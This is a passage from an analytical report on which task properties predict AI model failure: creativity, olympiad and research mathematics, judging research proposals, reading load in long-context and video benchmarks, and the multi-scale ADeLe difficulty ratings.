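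Spatial tasks have the same complication, because most of them also involve reading a picture. For Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while in informal trials people could do the task in well under half an hour. The test combines recognising parts in a photograph, interpreting drawings and matching shapes, so a single score can't separate these skills.

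### How FrontierMath's authors rate their problems

Epoch AI asked the authors of FrontierMath's first three tiers, which hold 300 of its problems, to rate their own problems from 1 to 5 in three ways. One rating was for the background knowledge a problem needs, another for how precisely the solver has to execute the steps, and another for creativity. In 2025, Epoch AI compared these ratings with Deep Think's results. A negative correlation means that the model did worse on problems with higher ratings:

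| Rating | Correlation with Deep Think's success |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Precise execution | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

The need for creativity was the weakest predictor of failure, as it was for most other models that Epoch AI tested. This is surprising if a lack of creativity holds models back. Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can replace creativity, since a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. A problem that seems to its author to require great creativity may need only a known technique.

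None of the ratings predicts success well, though. Based on the squared correlations, precision accounts for about 6% of the variation in success, background for 5% and creativity for less than 1%. With roughly 300 problems, chance can move each correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so creativity might matter nearly as much as the other two. Different authors may also mean different things by a rating of 4, which would weaken all three correlations.

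These results come from a model that solved 29% of the problems in those tiers. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of them, and 88% of a revised version of the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier. Fable 5 did as well on problems at the limit of what experts can solve as on the easier ones. The tiers that experts assigned therefore no longer predict this model's success, and it fails too few problems for the three ratings to explain much.

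### Olympiad problems and the insights they need

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading math contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, so every problem has a broadly similar time budget. Epoch AI describes three things that make the harder problems hard: abstraction (the need to derive general truths instead of working through formulas), creativity (the need for something new) and depth (the number of steps).

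Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) analyses how experimental models from Google and OpenAI handled that year's six problems. The difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs from 5 to 50:

| Problem | Rating | What a person needs | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight about a triangle of points | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
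| 2 | 20 | A long, tedious geometry argument | Worked through it |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious steps in number theory | Took the same steps |
| 4 | 15 | A straightforward analysis of cases | Took the same steps |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious steps in algebra | Took the same steps |
| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Failed to find even the answer |

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests. The solver has to cover a triangular pattern of points with straight lines. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition. The stronger models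 could still make up for that weakness with a long calculation.

Problem 6 needed creativity, abstraction and depth, so the failure doesn't show which of these the models lacked. The 2024 contest is more informative, because AlphaProof solved a problem that almost no contestant could and failed on one that about a third of them solved.

The problem AlphaProof solved was to prove that any function with a certain property must also have a second property. Only 1% of contestants received full marks on it. People usually prove a series of general facts about such functions and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, which amounted to a long analysis of separate cases.

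In the problem it failed, a snail called Turbo must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the start, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find how many attempts he needs to be certain of crossing. Trying each column in turn would take up to 2,023 attempts.

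The answer is three. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. The rest of that column must be safe. He can enter it just below the monster from either the left or the right, and each route crosses one unknown square in the third row. That row has only one monster, so if the second attempt fails, the third must succeed. If the first monster is in an edge column, Turbo needs a different, staircase-shaped path down the board, but three attempts are still enough.

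This solution uses almost no mathematical knowledge and takes a few minutes to explain. Deep Think attempted the problem ten times in 2025, a year after the solution became public, and never solved it. Four times it gave the right number with completely wrong reasoning, and another four times it answered 2,022. It also failed all ten attempts at the function problem. AlphaProof's results show that tasks fewer people solve are not always harder for a machine. But AlphaProof was a specialised system with several days to work, so general language models may not show the same pattern.

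Problems that are harder for people were still generally harder for models in 2025. When Epoch AI placed problems from three contests on a single ten-point scale, publicly available models solved over 95% of those rated 5 or below. GPT-5 solved 69% of those rated 6, but it solved each of them at least once in four attempts, so the shortfall was due to unreliability. No model solved either of the two problems rated 9.

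In July 2026, models achieved perfect Olympiad scores for the first time. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* names two models, one from Huawei and one from Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The best models of 2025 had scored 35 of 42 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to GMA Network. Olympiad problems no longer mark a limit on what models can do. Someone would have to analyse the 2026 proofs, as Epoch AI did those of 2025, to learn whether the models found creative solutions or calculated their way through.

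### New ideas in the mathematics of late 2026

Research mathematics is a better test of originality, because a model can't have read the solution to an open problem. In a January 2026 interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered an Olympiad gold medal a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve. In June, the best model in a test called First Proof solved 6 of 10 previously unseen problems, which put it behind top mathematicians (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Three results from November and December go far beyond both Litt's baseline and the First Proof result.

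An operator transforms the points of a space much as a matrix does. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-defined lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. In December 2026, an internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent checking programs (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

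Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. Building a strange operator was therefore a familiar aim, but nobody had made one work in a Hilbert space. The model could not have recalled the whole answer. The proof's length doesn't show how much searching came before it, so we can't tell from the result whether the model had a sudden insight or eliminated thousands of failed constructions.

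OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is stronger evidence of abstraction. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. A model could in principle find a faster method by trying many and keeping the best, but a proof that no faster method exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Many researchers had also expected the exponent to be 2, so the model couldn't have reached the right answer by repeating the common opinion.

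The third result is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Khanna, Putterman and Song found a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified what GPT-6.2 Astra produced. This is unusually direct evidence of where the ideas came from, because mathematicians who worked closely with the model credit it with them. It doesn't show that the model could have chosen the problem or written a clear paper by itself.

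The models may have only recombined known techniques in some of these proofs, but that would be a poor reason to deny that the proofs contain new ideas. Epoch AI suggests that most human mathematical reasoning may also consist of recalling relevant results and applying them carefully.

A better objection is that famous successes don't reveal a success rate. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but we rarely learn how many others the models tried. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark that avoids this by fixing the list in advance, with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that had no known solution in August 2026. Models work without internet access but have a collection of mathematics papers and tools for algebra. Their scores will show how often they find new solutions, at least until the answers enter training data. The choice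 of problems also matters, because Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* points out that new results vary widely in importance.

The three results also don't show whether needing a new idea makes a task harder than its human completion time predicts, because nobody had finished any of these tasks and so they have no human completion time. The decades a problem stayed open don't measure that time, and neither do the Marmont letter's 217 years.

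### Judging research proposals

Choosing a good research question is different from answering one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that experts considered better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Even the best score, 60%, is weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of several scores is more likely to be inflated by luck than any single one. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, these results don't establish that models have become worse, but they show no sign of the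 rapid improvement seen in mathematics over the same months.

GPT-6.2 Astra could supply the main ideas for a spanning tree algorithm that researchers had sought for decades, but on TASTE it couldn't reliably pick the proposal that experts preferred. The need for new ideas is a poor explanation for this difference, since both TASTE proposals are already written. Schwartz also found that Claude could identify correct links between fields more easily than it could tell which ones mattered.

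TASTE is a limited test of reasoning. Its answer key consists of expert opinions, and the estimate for people suggests that they disagree with it almost a quarter of the time. A proposal that experts dislike may still turn out well. Models may also lack knowledge that safety researchers pick up from colleagues, such as which approaches failed in unpublished work, so a model could score low even if it reasons well about the information it has.

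Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs and the TASTE results fit this view. But the distinction concerns how people can check an answer, which is the part of a domain that Greenblatt emphasises, rather than the kind of thinking that produces it. Finding a counterexample can take original thinking even when the result is easy to verify, and summarising a long meeting can be routine work that is hard to verify.

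Olympiad proofs suggest that models can do well on tasks that can't be checked automatically. No program can fully verify a proof written in ordinary language, but Google's and OpenAI's models wrote five such proofs in 2025 without a logical gap and with only one submission each. Mathematicians agree closely on what makes a proof valid, and a model can learn that standard, whereas researchers agree much less on what makes a proposal promising.

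A version of TASTE with known outcomes would help separate these explanations. Researchers could collect pairs of proposals that teams had carried out but not yet published, and ask models and experts which proposal in each pair had produced the more useful result. If models predicted outcomes as well as the experts did, their low scores on TASTE would mostly reflect differences from expert opinion. If they did much worse, they would lack either knowledge or judgment that the experts have, and giving both groups the same background notes would help show which.

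## Reading load: how much material must be taken in first

Some tasks take people a long time mainly because they involve a lot of reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, 75,000 words take over five hours. A language model processes the same text, roughly 100,000 tokens, far faster, so a task that is mostly reading may be easier for a model than its human completion time suggests. But it may be harder if the answer depends on hundreds of details scattered through the text. In most experiments, the number of pieces of information a model has to combine matters more than the length of the text.

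### What counts as reading load

The length of a task's instructions is a poor guide to how much the solver has to read. Kwa and colleagues write that the instructions for most of METR's longer tasks run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, but those instructions can refer to code, data and documentation that the solver also has to read.

Prior context, meaning what a person already knows about a project before starting a timed task, can replace some of this reading. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty code quickly and choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair, knowing what the organisation needs. A newcomer given the same task has far more to read, because they have to get all this from the code and documents, if anyone has written it down.

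The length of the material is also a poor guide to how much of it matters. The answer to a question about a 50,000-word contract may be in one sentence or may depend on every clause. Someone who can search for a keyword may read only a page of the contract.

### Two reading tasks of the same length

Suppose two tasks each involve a 75,000-word file and take a person about five and a half hours. In the first, the solver must find out why a company cancelled a project. The reason is given in a single passage, in words that a keyword search would miss. In the second, the solver must count exactly how many of the file's 735 customer reviews, each about 100 words long, are positive.

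For a model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve predicts a 43% success rate on both tasks. But if the model can find the passage as easily in a long file as in a short one, the cancelled project task is more like a ten-minute task, with a predicted success rate of 94%. On the reviews task, a model that misjudges one review in 500 would get all of them right only 23% of the time. Its chance of reporting the correct total would be slightly higher, since two opposite mistakes can cancel out.

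### How baseliners spend their time

Reading takes up much of the recorded time even on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work.

This overhead makes the completion times of short tasks more similar than the amount of work they involve. That may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty so poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes.

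METR largely avoids the overhead on its shortest tasks. Its own employees do these in a web application that starts the timer after they have read the general instructions and stops it when they choose an answer. The time recorded for a 20-second task therefore covers only reading the question and answering it, while the time for a 5-minute task may include several minutes of preparation.

### Contractors and maintainers

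Prior context can change a task's human time far more than the instructions do. The internal repository issues mentioned in the first section show this well, because METR's maintainers had fixed them as part of their normal work before contractors tried them. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Maintainers also graded the models' solutions as they would a colleague's, from 0 for one that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept unchanged. These are the results for the four issues with times from both groups:

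| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o's average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors' times fit the models' results much better. On METR's main suite, the three models had horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. With those horizons and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve gives these predictions for the four issues:

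| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The comparison is rough, because the scores include partial credit and the contractor's fix for issue 8 earned only 0.25. But predictions based on the maintainers' times are off by a wide margin for all three models. The maintainers had already done most of the reading before they started, while the models and contractors had done none.

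Contractors' times still don't predict which issues a model will fix. No model completed Issue 11, which asked only for simple comments, though someone who doesn't know the surrounding code may have to read a lot of it to write them. Issue 9-2 took a contractor nearly as long as Issue 11, but o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually fixed it, so whatever slowed the contractor down was not a serious obstacle for them.

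The contractors' extra time was similar on all four issues, between 64 and 93 minutes. They seem to have needed a roughly fixed amount of time to get to know the code, rather than a fixed multiple of the maintainer's time. If so, prior context greatly changes the rating of a five-minute fix but barely affects that of a week-long project. But four issues are too few to establish this, and a bigger project may require learning more of the code.

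The timings on SWE-bench Verified fit the same pattern. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. Newcomers took a geometric mean of 33 minutes on the four fixes rated at under 15 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR had assumed for tasks in this bracket. But on two tasks rated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the annotators' estimate.

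### Adding irrelevant text

Researchers can test how reading load affects a model's success by keeping a question fixed and adding irrelevant text. The best-known early test hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asked the model to find it. Recent models do this so well that *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the basic version of the test as largely saturated. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) note in *Recursive Language Models* that leading models can reliably find a needle in over a million tokens, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read.

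Models may find it harder to use information in a long input than to locate it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. They put the facts at the start because *Lost in the Middle*, a study of earlier models, had found that models often miss information in the middle of a long input. They also asked each model to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

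Du and colleagues padded 1,000 general-knowledge problems with essays to reach 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of the problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the extra tokens, which hides them from the model but keeps the same distance between the facts and the question.

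The effect was much less regular in larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics, 1 point on general knowledge and nothing on simple sums. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge. If length generally lowered scores, the losses should have been more similar.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that other text in the input harms retrieval only when it competes with the evidence for the model's attention. Attention is the mechanism that gives each token in the input a weight when the model produces its next word. The share that goes to the evidence is

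a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where

- a is the share of attention on the evidence;
- s is the evidence's score, which is higher the better it matches what the model is looking for;
- sⱼ is the score of each other token.

Suppose exp(s) is 1,000 for the evidence and 0.01 for each of 10,000 unrelated tokens. The unrelated tokens add only 100 to the denominator, so the evidence keeps 91% of the attention. Adding another passage that matches as well as the evidence does would cut the evidence's share to 48%.

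Liu tested this on five small open models, which had to recall a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. When the rest of the text was neutral, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the rest of the text was made up of sentences of the same form, many giving codes for other things and some giving a different code for the river.

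Almost all the drop in scores came from the sentences that gave the river a different code. A person who read two codes, with no way to tell which was right, couldn't answer reliably either, so the low scores partly reflect an ambiguous question. The result for neutral text is more useful because it shows that even a very small model can find one fact among 32,000 tokens almost as well as in a sentence by itself.

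Liu's experiment also casts doubt on the masking test. At 32,000 tokens, masking neutral text lowered the same model's score by 46 points, although leaving the text visible didn't lower it at all. Masking creates long gaps in the tokens' position numbers that don't occur in training, so it may cause errors that ordinary long text doesn't.

Length may still make reasoning harder. Adding blank space to general-knowledge questions lowered the model's score from 59% to 36% at about 4,000 tokens, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than 2 points, so the kind of filler matters even when none of it is relevant. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text left accuracy fairly stable on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, but lowered it markedly on HotpotQA, where the model has to connect facts from several passages.

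Stronger models seem to handle long texts better. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models on complete novels and found that most became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The steep drops in accuracy in small models are therefore weak evidence about how much length affects the best models of late 2026.

### Long videos

The amount of material can have little effect on success in video benchmarks. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times as long (3.9 doublings), so the model's log-odds of success fell by at most about 0.2 per doubling, a third of the typical slope for software tasks.

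Other video benchmarks gave similar results. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o scored only 10% lower on the longest videos (up to an hour) than on the shortest (8 to 15 seconds). Models usually did worse on the shortest videos than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. On LVBench, video length barely affected success.

Long videos may contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR tested whether accuracy depends on the length of the relevant footage. It used CG-Bench, which marks the segments a viewer needs to answer each question. Across 3,000 questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 0.87 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled in length. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so there may be no relationship. Even a fall of 2.1 points per doubling would mean that 60 times as much relevant footage lowered accuracy by only about 12 points.

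METR's explanation is that answering a question about a longer video doesn't usually take more steps. A question about an hour-long film may require the viewer to connect two or three moments, the same number as a question about a short clip. The results are weaker evidence about human completion time, because nobody timed people on these questions, and a person with a video player can skip to the useful parts.

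### Combining many pieces

Models do much worse when a longer input contains more items to process. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models collections of up to 2,000 short items. The tasks included counting positive film reviews, adding up the answers to arithmetic problems and counting the people named in a set of sentences. The researchers used only items that all the models in the comparison had handled correctly one at a time, so no item was too hard by itself.

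All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items. With 1,000 or more, none gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 all of them were right less than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues then padded each item with irrelevant sentences, which raised its average length from 136 tokens to 326. A person who read every word would need about a minute per item instead of 26 seconds. But for a given number of items, the models' success rates hardly changed.

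The number of items also correlated more strongly with success (−0.61) than total length did (−0.37). Longer inputs usually contained more items, and among inputs with the same number of items, length did not correlate significantly with success.

Some of the collapse may come from the test conditions. The models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item in a collection of 2,000. When Chen and colleagues asked a group of cheaper models to list their answer for each item before giving a total, nearly 30% of the outputs at 2,000 items were too badly formatted to score. The models also had no tools, and only an exact total counted, though a business that wants to know roughly what share of its reviews are positive could tolerate a few mistakes.

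*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on statistics about large collections of short texts, such as which label is most common or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. Another part of the benchmark asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens, even with partial credit for near misses. They classified the texts easily but struggled mainly to find the relevant ones and combine the results.

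Older experiments suggest why combining information is hard. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a list of 100 fictional students and asked for everyone who had attended a particular university. GPT-4o always found the right student when there was only one, but it never found all of them when there were ten. When prompted to check every student in turn and keep a running list, it found all ten in 90% of cases.

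Yu and colleagues count N + (n² + n)/2 steps for this method, where N is the number of items and n is the number of matches. With 100 students and ten matches, the model takes 100 steps to check the students and another 55 to rewrite the list of matches as it grows from one name to ten. GPT-4o wrote about 1,700 tokens using this method, compared with 12 when it answered directly. Current reasoning models often work through a list this way without being told to, but the number of steps still grows with the number of items. Bertsch and colleagues found that 56% of a sample of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at the Oolong benchmark ended without an answer, apparently because the model often ran out of room while labelling examples one by one.

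A person also has to deal with every item, so human completion time partly reflects this difficulty. It does so less when the person spends most of that time reading. In the padded version of Chen and colleagues' test, 100 items contain more text than 200 items without padding, so a careful reader might take longer on the 100 items even though they are easier for models.

### Ordinary questions about long documents

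Real questions about long documents usually depend on far fewer pieces. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The relevant passages typically made up only 0.66% of the text, which in a document of 100,000 tokens is about two minutes of reading. For each question, the researchers measured three properties besides length:

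- Scope is the share of the text that is relevant, S/L, where S is the number of relevant tokens and L is the total.
- Dispersion is (H − S)/(L − S), where H is the distance from the start of the first relevant passage to the end of the last. It shows how much of the irrelevant text lies between relevant passages.
- Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before.

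For example, two relevant passages of 500 tokens each in a text of 100,000 tokens give a scope of 1%. The dispersion is also 1% if 990 tokens separate them, and 100% if they are at opposite ends of the text. Finding out which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because a solver can look up the dates in either order but needs both before comparing them.

Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse as scope, length, depth and dispersion increased. Qin and colleagues compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property, holding the others fixed. Scores were lower at the 75th percentile by 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Greater length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered, but by 1.1 points when dispersion was low.

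These effects are small. Performance drops only about 2 points with length when the evidence is dispersed, although Qin and colleagues write that it "degrades sharply". For a model that succeeds half the time, that drop is equivalent to making the task take a person about 10% longer. The comparison covers only the middle half of the questions from each source, so more extreme differences would lower performance more. The effects also varied between models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions that needed more of the text.

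The large failures on counting tasks are compatible with the small effects on ordinary questions because counting requires combining many more pieces of information. A question about a long report may depend on only three passages, while a tally of 1,000 reviews depends on all of them. Other recent benchmarks also show that models are better at finding information than combining it. On *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 on basic retrieval but 57.72 on tasks that required combining information from across a text. On *MINTEval* (2026), a test of agents' memory, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recalled single items with over 80% accuracy when it had the full history. Questions that required combining several items, especially counting, were harder.

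### Splitting up the material

An agent doesn't have to take in all the material at once. Zhang and colleagues tested a method in which the long text stays in a file and the model writes code to search it, cut it into parts and send each part to another copy of a model. The code then combines the answers. They compared this recursive method with GPT-5 working alone and with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that also ran GPT-5 and could open the text as a file:

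| Task | Length in tokens | What the answer depends on | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | A few documents out of 1,000 | 0% | 94% | 91% |
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | A few files of code | 24% | 64% | 62% |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | Nearly every entry | 44% | 52% | 56% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | Nearly every pair of entries | 0.1% | 5% | 58% |

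GPT-5 on its own scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit into its input. A person would need 300 to 600 hours to read them all, yet an ordinary agent with a file and a search tool answered almost every question. A person would search too, so the human completion time would be much shorter. Estimating that time from the length of the material would greatly overstate the difficulty for both people and models.

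The texts in OOLONG-Pairs are only 32,000 tokens long, which a person could read in under two hours, but GPT-5 on its own scored close to zero on them, and OpenCode did worse than on any other task in the table. The benchmark's questions depend on how entries relate to each other, and 1,000 entries form almost 500,000 pairs. The recursive method did much better because a program can loop through the entries reliably. When Zhang and colleagues let the copies call further copies, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76%.

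This means that models' ability to handle long text explains less of the difficulty. If a task is easy to divide, good tools can remove much of the reading load, and a test without tools will overstate its difficulty for an agent. But *SagaScale* found that giving a model the whole novel could easily beat step-by-step searching, as long as the model could handle the length. A plot is harder to divide than a list of reviews, because the meaning of one scene may depend on something that happened 200 pages earlier.

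Agents also have to realise that they need to read something, and when one fails because it never opened a file, the file's length isn't the cause. Kwa and colleagues describe a task whose instructions mentioned a document on how to use a piece of software. Even agents that eventually succeeded usually began by guessing the commands, and opened the document only after getting an error. Other agents submitted answers before they had looked at all the relevant code. These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

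## Measuring the factors together

Domain, obscurity, type of reasoning and reading load tend to vary together, and each can change how long a task takes a person. For example, obscure tasks take longer because people have to look things up, so comparing tasks with the same human completion time removes part of the effect of obscurity. Researchers have rated thousands of tasks on many properties at once. The ratings help predict which tasks models will fail, but it is much harder to tell from them which property causes the failures.

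### Why the factors are hard to separate

Consider three invented programming tasks and the model from the first section, with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6:

| Task | Main work | Looking things up | Human completion time | Model's success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar library | 60 minutes | None | 60 minutes | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same task, rare library | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 50% | 0 |
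| Long, familiar library | 120 minutes | None | 120 minutes | 65% | 0.6 |

Switching to the rare library lowers the model's log-odds of success by 1.2. An evaluator who compares only tasks of equal human time would find a drop of 0.6, because they would compare the rare-library task with the long task that uses a familiar library. This comparison leaves out the other 0.6, because the rare library also makes the task take longer for humans.

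Obscurity could even seem to make no difference. If people needed three hours to look things up instead of one, the rare-library task would take them four hours. METR's curve would then predict a 50% success rate, which is exactly what the model achieves.

Someone choosing between the two libraries needs the full drop of 1.2, while someone who already knows the human time and wants a better prediction needs the drop of 0.6, which is the task's residual difficulty. The smaller figure understates the total effect of obscurity.

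The effects of factors that occur together can also be hard to separate. If every task with a rare library also came with an enormous codebase, no statistical analysis of those tasks could show which of the two made models fail. Real collections usually include a few exceptions, such as an obscure task with little to read, but then the estimates of each factor's effect depend heavily on those few tasks.

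### ADeLe's 18 scales

The most ambitious attempt to measure many kinds of difficulty at once is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, define 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Nature published the study in April 2026. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for the highest demands:

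| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics; everyday knowledge |
| Reasoning | Logical; quantitative; spatial and physical; forming abstractions; understanding other people's minds |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Recognising relevant information; managing several lines of thought; knowing what one doesn't know |
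| Language and attention | Understanding text; expressing ideas; finding specific items in a body of material |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

In a well-known psychology puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are roughly logarithmic. A group of 10 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can meet a level-1 demand, and each further level needs a group ten times larger. Level 3 needs 1,000 people, which means that about 3 in every 1,000 people could meet a level-3 demand.

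Atypicality, the scale closest to obscurity, combines two of the four kinds of obscurity in one number. It covers both how uncommon a kind of task is and how unlikely the exact item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests.

Volume is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task, so despite its name it is closer to human completion time than to reading load. A one-line question that needs an hour of algebra could have the same volume as a simple question about a long document. Zhou and colleagues included volume because a test can become harder just by getting bigger. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but takes no more skill at arithmetic.

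A nineteenth score, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, using written instructions with three sample questions for each level. To check the instructions, five people rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then worked out a consensus rating for each question, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86.

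This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o interpret the scales the same way, but they could still make the same mistakes. Atypicality is the most doubtful scale in this respect, because neither the raters nor GPT-4o could look up how often a question had appeared in a model's training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. They fitted a curve of success against level of demand for each model on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's 50% horizon. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

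Most questions make several demands at once, so the researchers tried to isolate each scale by leaving out questions that rated higher on any other scale. For natural sciences, that left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. But a question's logic rating can still be as high as its science rating, so a question rated 4 for science can also be rated 4 for logic. Some of the drop in success on the science curve may therefore come from harder logic.

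### Which scales predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the 19 scores whether the model would answer a question correctly. They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

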